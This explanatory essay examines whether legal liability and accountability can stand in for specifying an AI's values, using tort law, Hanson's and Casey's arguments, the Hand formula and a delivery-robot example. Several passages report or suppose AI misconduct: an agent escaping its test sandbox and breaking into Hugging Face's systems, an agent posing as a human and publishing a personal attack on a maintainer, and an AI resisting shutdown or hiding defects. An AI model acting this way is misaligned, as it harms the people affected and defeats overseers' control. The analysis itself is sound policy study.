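# Can Liability and Accountability Replace Specifying an AI's Values?

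## What it means to specify an AI's values and to hold someone liable

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that drives a vehicle or approves loans has to make trade-offs, and most work on AI safety assumes that somebody must decide beforehand how it should make them. One proposal for governing AI, a version of which the economist Robin Hanson has defended, holds instead that nobody needs to settle which values an AI should have, so long as some person or company must answer for what it does. Critics make two main objections. The first is that liability law depends on standards such as "negligence", "reasonable care" and "harm", which courts cannot apply without making the kind of contested value judgments the proposal's supporters hoped to avoid. The second is that courts impose liability only after the harm, which is too late when the harm is catastrophic or irreversible.

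Suppose a company runs small wheeled robots that carry medicines along the pavement from pharmacies to people's homes, and an AI model that the company trained sets their speed from moment to moment. If the robots go faster, medicine arrives sooner and each robot can serve more patients, but the robots also hit more pedestrians, and hit them harder. The patients who gain from speed are mostly not the pedestrians who bear the risk, and the risk is greatest for pedestrians who are slow to get out of the way, such as small children or people on crutches. Any speed strikes some balance between these people's interests, whether or not anyone at the company has thought about it.

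### The two halves of alignment

Researchers call the work of getting an AI system to act as it should "alignment". *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a normative problem, specifying how the system should act, and a technical problem, making the system comply. For the delivery robots, the normative problem is deciding how much danger to pedestrians is acceptable for a faster delivery. Once that is decided, the technical problem is getting the model to drive accordingly, even on a wet evening in a street unlike any it met in training, without exploiting a loophole. If the company rewards it in training for every delivery without a recorded collision, it may learn to brush past people too lightly for the sensors to register.

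Specifying an AI system's values means that, before it acts, someone states or trains into it what it should aim for, what it should avoid and how it should make trade-offs. Developers, the companies that train and release AI models, already do this. According to Kolt and colleagues, a developer usually writes down a set of principles, people or other AI models grade the system's outputs against them, and the developer trains the system to produce outputs that score better. They add that the choice of principles is often opaque and that the public has little say in it.

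The dispute over liability is mainly about the normative half, which is hard because people disagree even when they have the same facts. Someone waiting for heart medication and the father of a toddler could study the same accident statistics and still want different speeds, and neither would be making a mistake that better data could correct.

Saying that the robots should do what people want does not help much, because "what people want" can mean several things. The dispatcher might instruct the robots to get there as fast as possible, but she surely intends them to do so without knocking anyone over. If the model instead infers people's preferences from their behaviour, it may treat pedestrians stepping into the gutter to let robots pass as a sign that they don't mind, when in fact they have only got used to it. What would be good for everyone concerned is different again, and so is what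 would be fair to them. Having the model copy human couriers would not spare the company from choosing values, because somebody must choose the couriers, and those who earn a fee per parcel will teach the model to hurry.

The other difficulty is that no list covers every case. A safety rule that robots must never exceed walking pace would also slow down a robot carrying an adrenaline injector along an empty street to someone who cannot breathe. The company can write an exception for emergencies, but then it needs rules for what counts as an emergency and what to do if the street isn't empty. Kolt and colleagues accept that written specifications will inevitably fail to cover some situations, and they say the same of law.

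### Forms of liability

Liability is a legal duty to pay for, or otherwise make good, harm for which one is legally responsible. The liability discussed here falls mostly under tort law, which lets injured people sue those who injured them. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone owes a general duty to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk to take reasonable care not to injure them or damage their property. An injured pedestrian can therefore sue the robot company without having signed a contract with it or even heard of it.

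Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. To decide what precautions the defendant should reasonably have taken, courts look at earlier cases and expert opinion. They treat the breach of a relevant safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, and give a lot of weight to whether the defendant followed the customs of its industry. One famous American test, the Hand formula, compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent.

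*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that a careless defendant is liable only if the carelessness caused the injury. If the company never tested its robots on wet pavements and a robot hits someone on a dry one, the lack of testing may not have caused the accident.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. The company would owe the pedestrian for a broken wrist even if no sensible person could fault the robot's driving. Courts apply one form of strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care could reduce it, how common the activity is and whether it is socially valuable on balance, and they are slow to add new activities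 to the list. A court applying strict liability therefore doesn't have to judge the defendant's care, but the decision to impose it can still depend on a judgment about the activity's value.

The Brookings Institution's *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* defines products liability as the area of law that provides remedies for injury or property damage caused by product defects, and for harm caused by misrepresentations about products. It mixes strict rules with some that come close to negligence, in a balance that varies between American states, though people often describe it as strict. Ramakrishnan notes that it covers only products that someone has sold or otherwise distributed commercially, so it does not cover a model that a thief steals from its developer or one that the developer uses only in-house. Whether an AI model is a product remains unsettled in the United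 States, although the trial court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an early and prominent chatbot case, held in 2025 that chatbots are products.

Vicarious liability makes one party pay for a wrong that another commits on its behalf, as when an employer pays for an injury an employee causes while doing the job. Some scholars want to extend this to AI, so that a developer or user would pay whenever a system does something that would be a tort if a person did it. Ramakrishnan thinks this would make courts focus on the wrong conduct. For example, a developer might carelessly give a model an unreliable reference database, and the model might then tell a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. The model may have acted reasonably in relying on the database, so a court that asks only whether the model behaved reasonably could miss the developer's fault.

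Ramakrishnan reads existing American law as clearly applying only one of these forms, ordinary negligence, to AI developers. For now, then, assigning liability without specifying an AI's values mostly means asking courts to decide what reasonable care is. The first objection is to this step.

Lawyers use *ex ante* for what comes before the conduct or harm and *ex post* for what comes after it. A legal speed limit for pavement robots is ex ante, and so is value specification. Damages for a broken wrist are ex post. Some measures fall in between, such as a regulator's fine for breaking the speed limit when no one was hurt, which comes after the conduct but does not require an injury. The distinction is also less sharp in practice because ex post payments reduce risk mainly by changing what people do ex ante. A company that expects to pay for collisions has a reason to prevent them, at least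 up to the point where the damages would exceed everything it owns.

### Accountability

Supporters of the proposal often speak of accountability as well as liability, and accountability is the wider idea. Many later writers borrow the definition from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), where Bovens, a scholar of public administration, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

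Say that after a run of collisions the city council summons the robot company. The company is the actor and the council is the forum. The company must explain why its robots drive as they do. Councillors question the explanation and decide whether it is good enough, and if it isn't, the company may lose its permit. A company that merely publishes its collision figures is being transparent, which Bovens distinguishes from being accountable, because nobody in particular can question it. He also insists that consequences be possible, though they can be as informal as bad publicity.

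A court is one kind of forum and damages are one kind of consequence, so a negligence trial is a case of accountability. But liability and accountability can each occur without the other. A company can settle every claim promptly and never explain itself to anyone. A council can get a full explanation from the company and revoke its permit, even if the injured pedestrian receives no compensation.

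Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same scheme to AI. His forums include managers who review developers' work, regulators who audit companies, and voters who judge politicians on their AI policies. He adds a last step, in which the forum's judgment leads to changes in the AI, because he sees better future conduct as the goal and punishment as only a means to it. Bovens had similarly observed that government officials who expect a bad verdict change their policies before it comes.

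DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that today's AI systems cannot themselves be the actor held liable. A human courier who speeds through a crowd knows that she may lose her job. Engineers can retrain a model or switch it off afterwards, but this gives it no personal stake when it picks a speed. The people and organisations around it bear the consequences. This is consistent with the proposal, which was always about making some person or company answer, but it means that liability can influence the robot's driving only through the company's decisions.

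Under this definition, a forum has to judge the actor by some standard, but nothing in their relationship supplies one. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, concludes that accountability is mainly a way to check whether people have complied with standards that somebody has already settled. He gives the example of a functionary who faithfully carries out the orders of a genocidal regime and is, in many respects, perfectly accountable. Forums also differ in their standards. A court would ask whether the robot company broke the law, while a patients' association might ask why the medicine was late, so the same driving log could satisfy one and appal the other.

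Bovens regards legal accountability as the least ambiguous kind, because courts work from detailed statutes and precedents. This is true of road accidents, where judges can draw on a century of cases, but less so of pavement robots, where the first judge to hear a case will have to reason from cases about cars, bicycles and dogs. Lechterman argues that accountability can still be useful where standards are immature, because having to give an account can expose gross wrongs that nearly everyone condemns, and the accounts themselves can help people work out better standards. This gives the proposal some support, provided people can survive the early mistakes.

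### Three questions that the debate often merges

Arguments about AI and responsibility tend to run together three questions that have different answers:

- Who pays? When a robot breaks a pedestrian's wrist, the cost may fall on the company, on its insurer, on whoever built the robot, or on the pedestrian.
- What counts as wrong or harmful? A broken wrist plainly counts as harm. It is less obvious whether a bad fright does, or the loss to an elderly man who stops going out because of the robots, or the delay to a patient whose medicine came late because they crawled. Under negligence there is also the matter of whether the robot's speed was careless.
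- What does the AI itself aim at? This is about what the model pursues and avoids, and at what rate it trades one for the other, when it chooses a speed.

DeBardeleben draws a related distinction, in which alignment acts on the model's behaviour, accountability on a human actor, and liability on the organisation that deploys or sells the system. He gives a real case in which treating these as one thing would mislead. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction) escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the available evidence, the agent was still pursuing the goal OpenAI had set it, solving the benchmark, although many people would say that it "went rogue". OpenAI had also reduced the model's tendency to refuse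 such tasks and had relied on containment that failed. A precise description of the agent's aim would not settle who should pay for the break-in, and a court could decide who pays without changing that aim.

The proposal assumes a connection between the three questions. If the law firmly establishes who pays, the payer will make sure the AI's aims are tolerable, and no one else need specify them. This idea has some merit, but the payer owes damages only for what the law counts as harm, and the law leaves out a good deal. Ramakrishnan notes that American negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely emotional or economic injury only in narrow circumstances. A pedestrian whom the robots terrify but do not otherwise harm will therefore usually have no claim, so if the company trains its model only to minimize damages, that training will not teach the model to avoid terrifying people.

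## The case for assigning responsibility instead of defining values

Most people live safely among strangers whose values they have never examined. They don't know what the driver in the next lane values, but they expect her to stop at red lights, and they know the law can make her pay damages if she runs one and hits them. Supporters of assigning responsibility think the same arrangement can work for AI. They accept that AI systems have aims and that some aims are worse than others, but they would let whoever has to pay for any harm a system causes choose its aims.

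### Hanson's argument from choosing a country

Hanson gave an early version of the argument in 2009, just after a workshop at which about two dozen experts had mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He thought they were missing the big picture. People who had to move to another country, he wrote, would look for one where they could earn a good living, buy what they like cheaply, and not fear for their lives or property. They would hardly choose by looking up how each population answers survey questions about its values. Hanson thought people should judge immigrants and robots in much the same way. On his view, if robots get what they want through trades that both sides accept, what they want shouldn't matter much to anyone else.

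Hanson argued that as long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want them to be as capable as possible, because capable robots make productive partners. This assumes the robots settle disputes by law rather than force. Once robots are far more capable than humans, he argued, people will be more like retirees choosing where to live, who have no skills to sell and mainly need the locals to respect their savings. He expected the robots' economy to be so rich that even modest property would keep humans in comfort.

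Hanson defended the view again in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that a powerful AI with the wrong values would bring disaster, even if it were merely indifferent to human existence. To Hanson, this looked like the old fear of foreigners. He argued that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between very different peoples, and require only that each side can predict and understand the other. Shared values can even make things worse, he said, because rich newcomers who love sea views will outbid you for a house on the coast, whereas you wouldn't have to compete with people who prefer mountains. When readers took him to mean that robots' values made no difference, he denied it and said that worrying about values distracts people from better precautions, such as putting humans and robots under the same institutions.

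The comparison with immigrants is weaker than it looks because immigrants arrive with ordinary human motives that the law relies on, including a wish to stay out of prison and keep what they own. A robot has only the motives its training gives it, so somebody has to make it law-abiding. Some researchers now propose training AI systems to follow the law directly. That would still require specifying values, but far fewer than teaching a machine everything people care about would.

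The researcher Katja Grace had two doubts about Hanson's view. First, she thought that if developers could make an AI want what people want, this would be far better than trading with it. She compared what a person gains by trading with the world economy to what they would gain if the economy's main goal were to please them. Second, law seemed likely to protect people only while AI was about as weak as they were. An AI that could easily seize someone's property, and use it far better than the owner could, would seem to have no reason to trade.

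Even so, Grace expected law to matter more than values in practice, as long as AI improved incrementally and no single system overpowered everyone else. She reasoned that outsiders, meaning everyone except an AI system's own programmers, can check conduct more easily than values. It is hard to find out whether a company gave its workers their toilet breaks, but practically impossible to find out whether its policy on toilet breaks was the best one by some agreed set of values.

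She later partly changed her mind about the second doubt. The question of whether an AI would gain from robbing a human assumes one robber and one victim, but law involves a large group whose members have all committed to side with the victim. A member who wants to rob the weak has to recruit a majority in secret, and anyone it approaches may report it. A successful plot would also show that a majority can plunder a minority, and the plotters may be in the next minority. Neither deterrent depends on human kindness, so both might work on AIs.

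Grace did not know how much of the law's present stability comes from empathy and conformity, which AIs might lack. Her argument also fails if one AI is stronger than everyone else combined. It is weaker if an obvious line separates humans from robots, because everyone can then guess where the law would stop applying. She therefore opposed separate laws for the two groups, much as Hanson did.

Both of them imagined robots that take part in the legal system themselves and have something to lose. Today's models have nothing to lose, as DeBardeleben argues, so for now the law has to hold the company responsible.

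### The robot as Holmes's "bad man"

Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, makes the argument about companies. He starts from an 1897 essay in which the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone trying to understand the law to look at it as a bad man would. A bad man cares nothing for his neighbours' ethics, but he doesn't want to pay damages or go to jail, so he has as much reason as a good man to stay within the law. Casey puts a profit-maximizing company in the bad man's place and predicts that it will build robots that keep its expected legal bills low, rather than robots that follow the best moral theory.

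Casey's main example is a self-driving car that cannot stop in time when five teenagers chase a ball into the road from behind parked cars. It can hit them, or it can swerve and overturn, injuring its one passenger. If the company is strictly liable for everyone the car injures, it will want the car to swerve, because one payout is cheaper than five. But if the law bars people from recovering anything when their own carelessness contributed to the accident, the company will want the car to drive straight on, because it would owe the careless teenagers nothing but would have to pay an injured passenger.

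The second half of this example is too simple. Courts have traditionally refused to let defendants who acted intentionally or recklessly blame the victim's carelessness. A jury might well find that a company acted that way if it programmed its cars to hit careless teenagers because hitting them was cheaper. Casey himself calls the example an oversimplification that leaves out insurers, bad publicity and unpredictable courts. He thinks these would make the robots' behaviour more nuanced but no more ethical.

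Casey cites Tesla as evidence that companies already work this way. Tesla tied the speed of its Autopilot system closely to the posted limit. Every extra mile per hour puts somebody at more risk, so choosing a speed is a moral decision, and a large one when it affects millions of people. People assumed the engineers would look up the law, and nobody expected Tesla to publish a treatise on the right speed for each American road. But this is only one design choice, and it was easy because a legal limit already existed.

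Casey does not think society can avoid the moral question. The teenagers' case is morally the same in both places, and the car acts differently only because the liability rules differ, so it cannot be doing the right thing in both. He says people who dislike what the cars do should change the rule. This would move the moral decision from engineers and companies to voters and legislators, who would still have to make it. He also limits the argument to "narrow" AI, built for particular applications such as driving. A company can list most of the ways a car might injure someone, but it would find that much harder for a general-purpose model that can both draft contracts and probe computer networks.

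### Strict liability as a price

Economists make a more exact version of the argument by treating strict liability as a price. Just as a bakery pays for the flour it uses, a robot company under strict liability pays for the injuries its robots cause. The company can decide for itself how many injuries are worth preventing.

Say that the company must pay $50,000 for each injury and can run its robots at one of three speeds. Slower robots cost it money, because it needs more of them to make the same deliveries and loses some impatient customers. With invented figures for one year, the choice looks like this:

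| Speed | Cost of delay | Injuries | Damages | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | $0 | 10 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Medium | $200,000 | 4 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Slow | $450,000 | 1 | $50,000 | $500,000 |

If the company owed nothing for injuries, it would consider only the cost of delay and choose the fast speed. Under strict liability, it must also pay damages, so it compares the totals in the last column, where medium is cheapest. Slowing from fast to medium costs $200,000 and prevents six injuries, which saves $300,000 in damages. Slowing further costs another $250,000 but prevents only three more injuries, which saves $150,000. In general, the company picks the speed that minimizes the cost of its precautions plus the damages it expects to pay.

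Nobody outside the company had to know that medium was the right speed. A court has to find out whether a robot caused the injury and decide what the injury was worth, but it never has to see the cost of delay. A judge in a negligence case who wanted to apply the Hand formula would need that figure, and would have to get it from a company with a motive to exaggerate it. Regulators who wanted to set the speed in advance would need it too. (The court does choose the $50,000, and a different figure could lead to a different speed.)

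Strict liability also rewards precautions that no court has thought of. Suppose an engineer at the company finds that a padded bumper costing $60,000 a year would halve the injuries at medium speed. The company would save $100,000 in damages, so it would fit the bumper. Under negligence, it would have little reason to unless it expected a court to decide that reasonable companies fit padded bumpers, and a court is unlikely to decide that when only one engineer knows of the idea.

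The legal scholar Weil (2024) builds his case on these two advantages in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so requiring only established precautions will not be enough. He argues that strict liability would push developers to look for new precautions, and that developers understand their systems better than any agency does. Strict liability would also spare courts from judging whether developers took enough care in a highly technical field. Hanson's post *Foom Liability* similarly proposes strict liability for AI that rapidly improves itself, as the law does for dynamite and pet tigers, because the proper level of care is hard to judge.

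Weil describes the underlying problem as an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it. The textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the cost pay it. A tax works well for carbon dioxide because economists can estimate the damage from an average ton but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. He thinks the reverse is true of AI, because the risk added by a given training run is hard to estimate in advance, but people can often trace harm to the system that caused it and its developer. Because some harms would be too big for any company to pay for, he would add punitive damages in smaller cases.

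Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. AI may bring benefits that its developers cannot charge for, and a developer who pays for all the harm but collects only some of the benefit will innovate too little. For example, the robots might free up hospital beds by getting medicine to people at home, but the hospitals would not pay the company for this. Weil replies that governments can pay for such benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes, and that letting a company injure people for free is a badly targeted subsidy. He seems right that the subsidy is badly targeted, but his answer depends on governments actually paying for the benefits, which are often harder to measure than injuries.

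### Agreeing on who pays

Economists like strict liability because it saves information. Another argument for it starts from people's disagreement about values.

Casey illustrates this disagreement with surveys about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Around 90% of people say they would divert it, but in one study only about a quarter would do so if the one person were their romantic partner. Among professional philosophers, 68% would divert it, 8% would not, and the rest gave no clear answer. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that human values give developers no single target because they differ between people, conflict within each person, and shift over time. They shift partly because living with AI changes what people accept, so an AI system trained to match today's values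 might help make them out of date.

Liability seems to need much less agreement than defining values does. The toddler's father and the patient waiting for heart medication want the robot to move at different speeds, but both can accept that if it breaks the child's arm, the company should pay, not the family. People can also accept this without agreeing on the reason. A libertarian may accept it because the company damaged something that wasn't its own, an economist because it will make the company careful, and a churchgoer because people ought to make good the harm they do. And because courts decide cases one at a time, they can follow a change in values before anyone retrains a model.

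This is a good argument for having liability, but it proves less than its supporters need. Großmann discusses other researchers' similar proposal to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process instead of with anyone's preferred values. He finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but says it only moves the problem, since people then have to agree on what makes a process fair. Liability has a similar problem. The father and the patient agree about a broken arm because nearly everyone counts it as an injury. They may disagree again over how much the company should pay for it, or whether it should also pay when the robots merely frighten the child. The patient may also like the arrangement less once the company raises delivery prices to cover the damages.

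### When nobody seems to be responsible

The proposal also needs someone to hold responsible, and some philosophers doubt that there always is someone. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave this problem its name and starts from the premise that it is just to hold people responsible only for what they can control. Ordinary machines cause no difficulty because the manual describes what the machine will do. An operator who switches it on accepts those results, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else. For example, someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is to blame for the fire, but the maker is to blame if the candle explodes.

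Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot pet, that discovers by experiment that galloping saves its battery. It gallops around the flat, runs into a small child and injures him. Nobody programmed it to gallop. The parents only switched on a toy, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what it would learn. A machine that learns by trial and error must make errors, so testing before the sale could not have removed them all. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold people responsible for what such machines do. He also thinks society will not give the machines up, and so must find some way of dealing with this gap in responsibility.

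Matthias has since become more pessimistic, saying in The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023) that the gap was widening into an "abyss". The article also quotes the philosopher John Danaher, who thinks a gap can sometimes be welcome. Doctors who had to decide which Covid-19 patients got a ventilator faced choices with no good answer, and leaving such a choice to a machine might spare them the moral stain. Matthias replied that this would be worse than rolling dice, because dice are random, while the machine's decision would rest on somebody's values, which would be hard to see. If he is right, a system is not neutral just because nobody is responsible for it, and we would still need to ask about its values but have nobody to ask.

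One reply to Matthias is that people control more than he allows. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, points out that every machine-learning system starts with a goal chosen by a human. People also choose the training data, the safeguards and the setting where the system will operate. He compares a large language model to a die with a huge number of sides. The maker doesn't decide which side will land up, but does decide how many sides there are and how to weight them, and can fairly be held responsible for foreseeable kinds of results. On this view, Sony chose to let a hard object teach itself new ways of moving in homes with small children, even though it didn't choose the gallop.

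Hilbert admits that practical gaps remain. Many companies may contribute to one system, victims struggle to prove fault in a model nobody can interpret, some harms appear only after release, and lawsuits take years. His reply also covers only foreseeable kinds of harm, so it only partly closes Matthias's gap.

The other reply is that people can be made to pay for harm without being blamed for it. Matthias says early on that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, and much of his argument's force depends on that choice. But under strict liability, the keeper of an escaped tiger pays for the damage even if she was not at fault. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes strict liability as one of tort law's workarounds for cases where complicated technology makes causation or foreseeability hard to prove. If a toy company doesn't pay when its galloping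 toy injures a child, the child's family will, and they had even less control over how the toy learned. That is a reason to make the company pay, although it may seem unfair to charge it for a gallop it could not have predicted.

Once payment is separate from blame, legislators can choose the payer on practical grounds. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt suggests considering how well each party could have prevented the harm and whether it has the money to remedy it. He warns against choosing by culpability, because companies could then use an agent's autonomy as an excuse. A company might even escape liability by failing to control its own system, when the law should encourage it to keep control.

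The European Union has written a rule that would cover much of Matthias's example. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. It makes producers strictly liable for defects, including those a system acquires by learning after it has gone into use. If a producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes the product was defective. The injured child's lawyers would still have to show that galloping was a defect, but Sony could not defend itself by saying the robot learned to gallop at home.

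Some writers would go further and hold the AI itself accountable. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests finding ways to do this for agents that can cause significant harm, or else holding an associated entity, such as the owner, accountable. DeBardeleben sees a danger in penalizing the AI. Penalties deter only those who care about their own future, and an AI system that cared about its future might resist shutdown or hide its defects to keep its job, a risk that penalizing the owner does not create.

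### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill has passed into law, with an effective date of 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The legislature acted before any defendant was known to have used this defence successfully, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). The analysis took its example of a failed attempt from Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. The airline then refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt $812.02 in damages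 and fees.

Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, said in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) that it would help ensure accountability where AI causes harm. The bill's text is more modest. It removes one excuse but creates no new liability, so an injured person must still prove negligence, a product defect or some other recognised wrong. It expressly lets defendants use any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and show that somebody else was at fault. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the bill might stop companies from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved, and senators amended it in September 2025 to clarify what defendants could still argue.

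Part of Matthias's argument still applies because AB 316 makes an exception for foreseeability. Under AB 316, the maker of the galloping robot could not argue in a Californian court that the robot did it by itself. In a negligence case, it could still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the gallop, and if the jury agreed, the family would probably lose. Strict liability would handle this case better, because the company would have to pay even for harm it could not have foreseen. AB 316 therefore supports the claim that legislators can stop companies from blaming the machine, but it does not settle the choice between negligence and strict liability.

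A statute also can't guarantee that a victim will find the person it makes responsible. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that in some arrangements nobody is available to explain what happened and face the consequences, and that only changing the arrangement can fix this. They examined an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source system, that had submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. It had been posing as a human programmer, and for over a week nobody could identify its operator. A law like AB 316 would stop the operator from blaming the agent if the maintainer sued for defamation, but the maintainer would first have to find out whom to sue.

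## The case that reasonable care is itself a set of value judgments

If a pedestrian knows which company's robot broke her wrist and sues for negligence, she still has to prove that the company was careless. To decide that, a court needs some idea of how careful a robot company ought to be. Critics of the liability proposal say this is the same question about values that the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary, now answered by a judge or jury instead of an engineer.

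### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to reduce reasonable care to arithmetic came from a case about a barge that sank off Manhattan in January 1944. The *Anna C* was tied up at a pier with five other barges. Men from a tug adjusted the ropes carelessly, all six barges drifted away, and a tanker's propeller broke a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but the bargee employed to look after her had gone ashore the previous afternoon, and nobody else noticed the leak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too.

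Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. For example, a reasonable owner buys a $100 rope that would remove a one-in-ten chance of a $2,000 loss, because the expected loss is $200.

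Hand put no numbers into his formula. Part of B was the bargee's loss of freedom to go ashore, and Hand had no dollar figure for that. He noted that wartime crews were constantly moving barges about in a crowded harbour and might well do it badly in their hurry, but he also wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He concluded that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the man had an excuse, and he left open whether anyone had to be there at night. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

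Hand had acknowledged this difficulty seven years earlier in *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940), where he said that nobody can measure any of the three factors in practice. The seriousness of an injury and the interest a person must sacrifice to avoid it, he said, generally can't be measured even in theory. Deciding a case therefore always involves "some preference, or choice between incommensurables", meaning things with no common unit. In the Second Circuit's *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), he called attempts to quantify the factors illusory, and useful at most for showing which factor mattered in a given case.

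### What an injury is worth

Hand didn't run this calculation, but the invented figures for the delivery robots make it possible. Each year, slowing the robots from medium to slow costs $250,000 and prevents three injuries. If each injury counts as a $50,000 loss, the slower speed saves only $150,000, so the company may reasonably stay at medium. At $100,000 per injury, it saves $300,000, and staying at medium is negligent.

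Both calculations assume the same robots, pavements and accident statistics. The verdict changes when the value placed on an injury crosses about $83,000, and a court can't determine from more data about robots whether a broken wrist should be valued at more or less than that.

Strict liability spares the court from judging the company's care, but the court still has to value the injury. The company adds up its costs as before, and doubling the value of an injury changes its cheapest speed:

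| Speed | Cost of delay | Injuries | Total at $50,000 per injury | Total at $100,000 per injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | $0 | 10 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Medium | $200,000 | 4 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Slow | $450,000 | 1 | $500,000 | $550,000 |

At the lower value the company picks medium, and at the higher value it picks slow. No court tells it how fast to drive, but whoever sets the damages has largely made the choice for it. (The two kinds of liability do differ in who ends up paying. If an injury counts as $50,000, the robots run at medium under either, but the four people they hit get compensation only under strict liability.)

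One way economists estimate what injuries are worth is to look at how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. But a roofer agrees to the risk in exchange for pay and a pedestrian doesn't, so applying the roofer's price to a pedestrian's injury takes a position on what people owe to strangers.

Some losses are even harder to value in money. *McCarty v. Pheasant Run, Inc.* (2020), a book chapter, discusses a 1987 case in which an intruder entered a woman's hotel room through an unlocked courtyard door and assaulted her. Judge Richard Posner discussed the case in terms of the Hand formula and declined to hold the hotel liable. In the chapter's imagined dissent, Hannah Brenner Johnson objects to using the formula in cases of sexual violence because courts often undervalue and misunderstand what the victim has lost. Someone who shares her view could agree with Posner about the hotel's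 doors and the cost of guarding them and still find the hotel negligent.

A court also has to decide whose burdens count on the burden side of the formula. Suppose that slower deliveries also harm patients by $60,000 a year, a cost that never appears in the company's accounts. Adding this to the company's own $250,000 brings the cost of slowing down to $310,000, and medium is reasonable again even if each injury counts as $100,000. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the best foundation for AI liability, sees it as an advantage that courts can consider benefits to outsiders. That may be a good reason to prefer negligence, but it also requires the court to put a value on those benefits.

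### Efficiency or equal security

Many legal scholars reject the assumption, made so far in the robot example, that a court should decide what care is reasonable by adding up everyone's gains and losses and comparing the totals.

Posner is the best-known supporter of adding up costs and benefits. From the 1970s, first as a law professor and later as a judge, he claimed that Hand had only made explicit what courts had long meant by negligence. On this economic reading, a reasonable person takes every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and tort law exists to encourage such precautions. The reading still has defenders, such as Hylton (2024), who argues that economic theory has successfully explained the grounds of the common law of torts.

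Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, searched the case reports for the formula and found very few mentions of it. Hand mentioned the test in only eleven opinions during five decades as a federal judge. By July 2002, federal appeals courts had cited *Carroll Towing* only 57 times, and 25 of those citations came from Posner's own court after he joined it. Judges almost never describe the test to juries. Posner said that courts usually follow the formula without naming it, and these counts don't refute that. But if nobody tells jurors to compare total costs with total benefits, it is hard to be confident that they do.

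Wright's moral objection is that the formula doesn't account for who gets the benefits and who suffers the losses, which most people think matters. They think it is wrong to expose strangers to a substantial risk merely for one's own gain, even if the gain is larger than the expected harm. They also admire someone who runs into danger to save a person endangered by another's carelessness, even when the rescuer is more likely to get hurt than to succeed. Wright notes that courts won't call such a rescuer careless unless the attempt was foolhardy.

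Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, proposed a rival theory in which everyone has a right to roughly the same degree of security. Drivers impose similar risks on each other, so none of them can complain about the ordinary risks of driving. A pilot endangers the people whose houses he flies over, but they pose no comparable risk to him, so he should pay if he crashes into a house. Fletcher would make people who impose such "nonreciprocal" risks pay for the resulting injuries, even if the activity was worthwhile, unless they had an excuse such as compulsion. Fletcher (1986) later traced this view to Kant's principles and the cost-benefit view to utilitarianism.

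Keating starts from the idea that people who injure others bear some responsibility for the injury, and thinks it fairest to spread the cost of accidents among those who benefit from the risk. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein treats reasonable care as a way of giving people equal liberty and equal security, which rules out sacrificing one person's safety because the total convenience to others would be greater.

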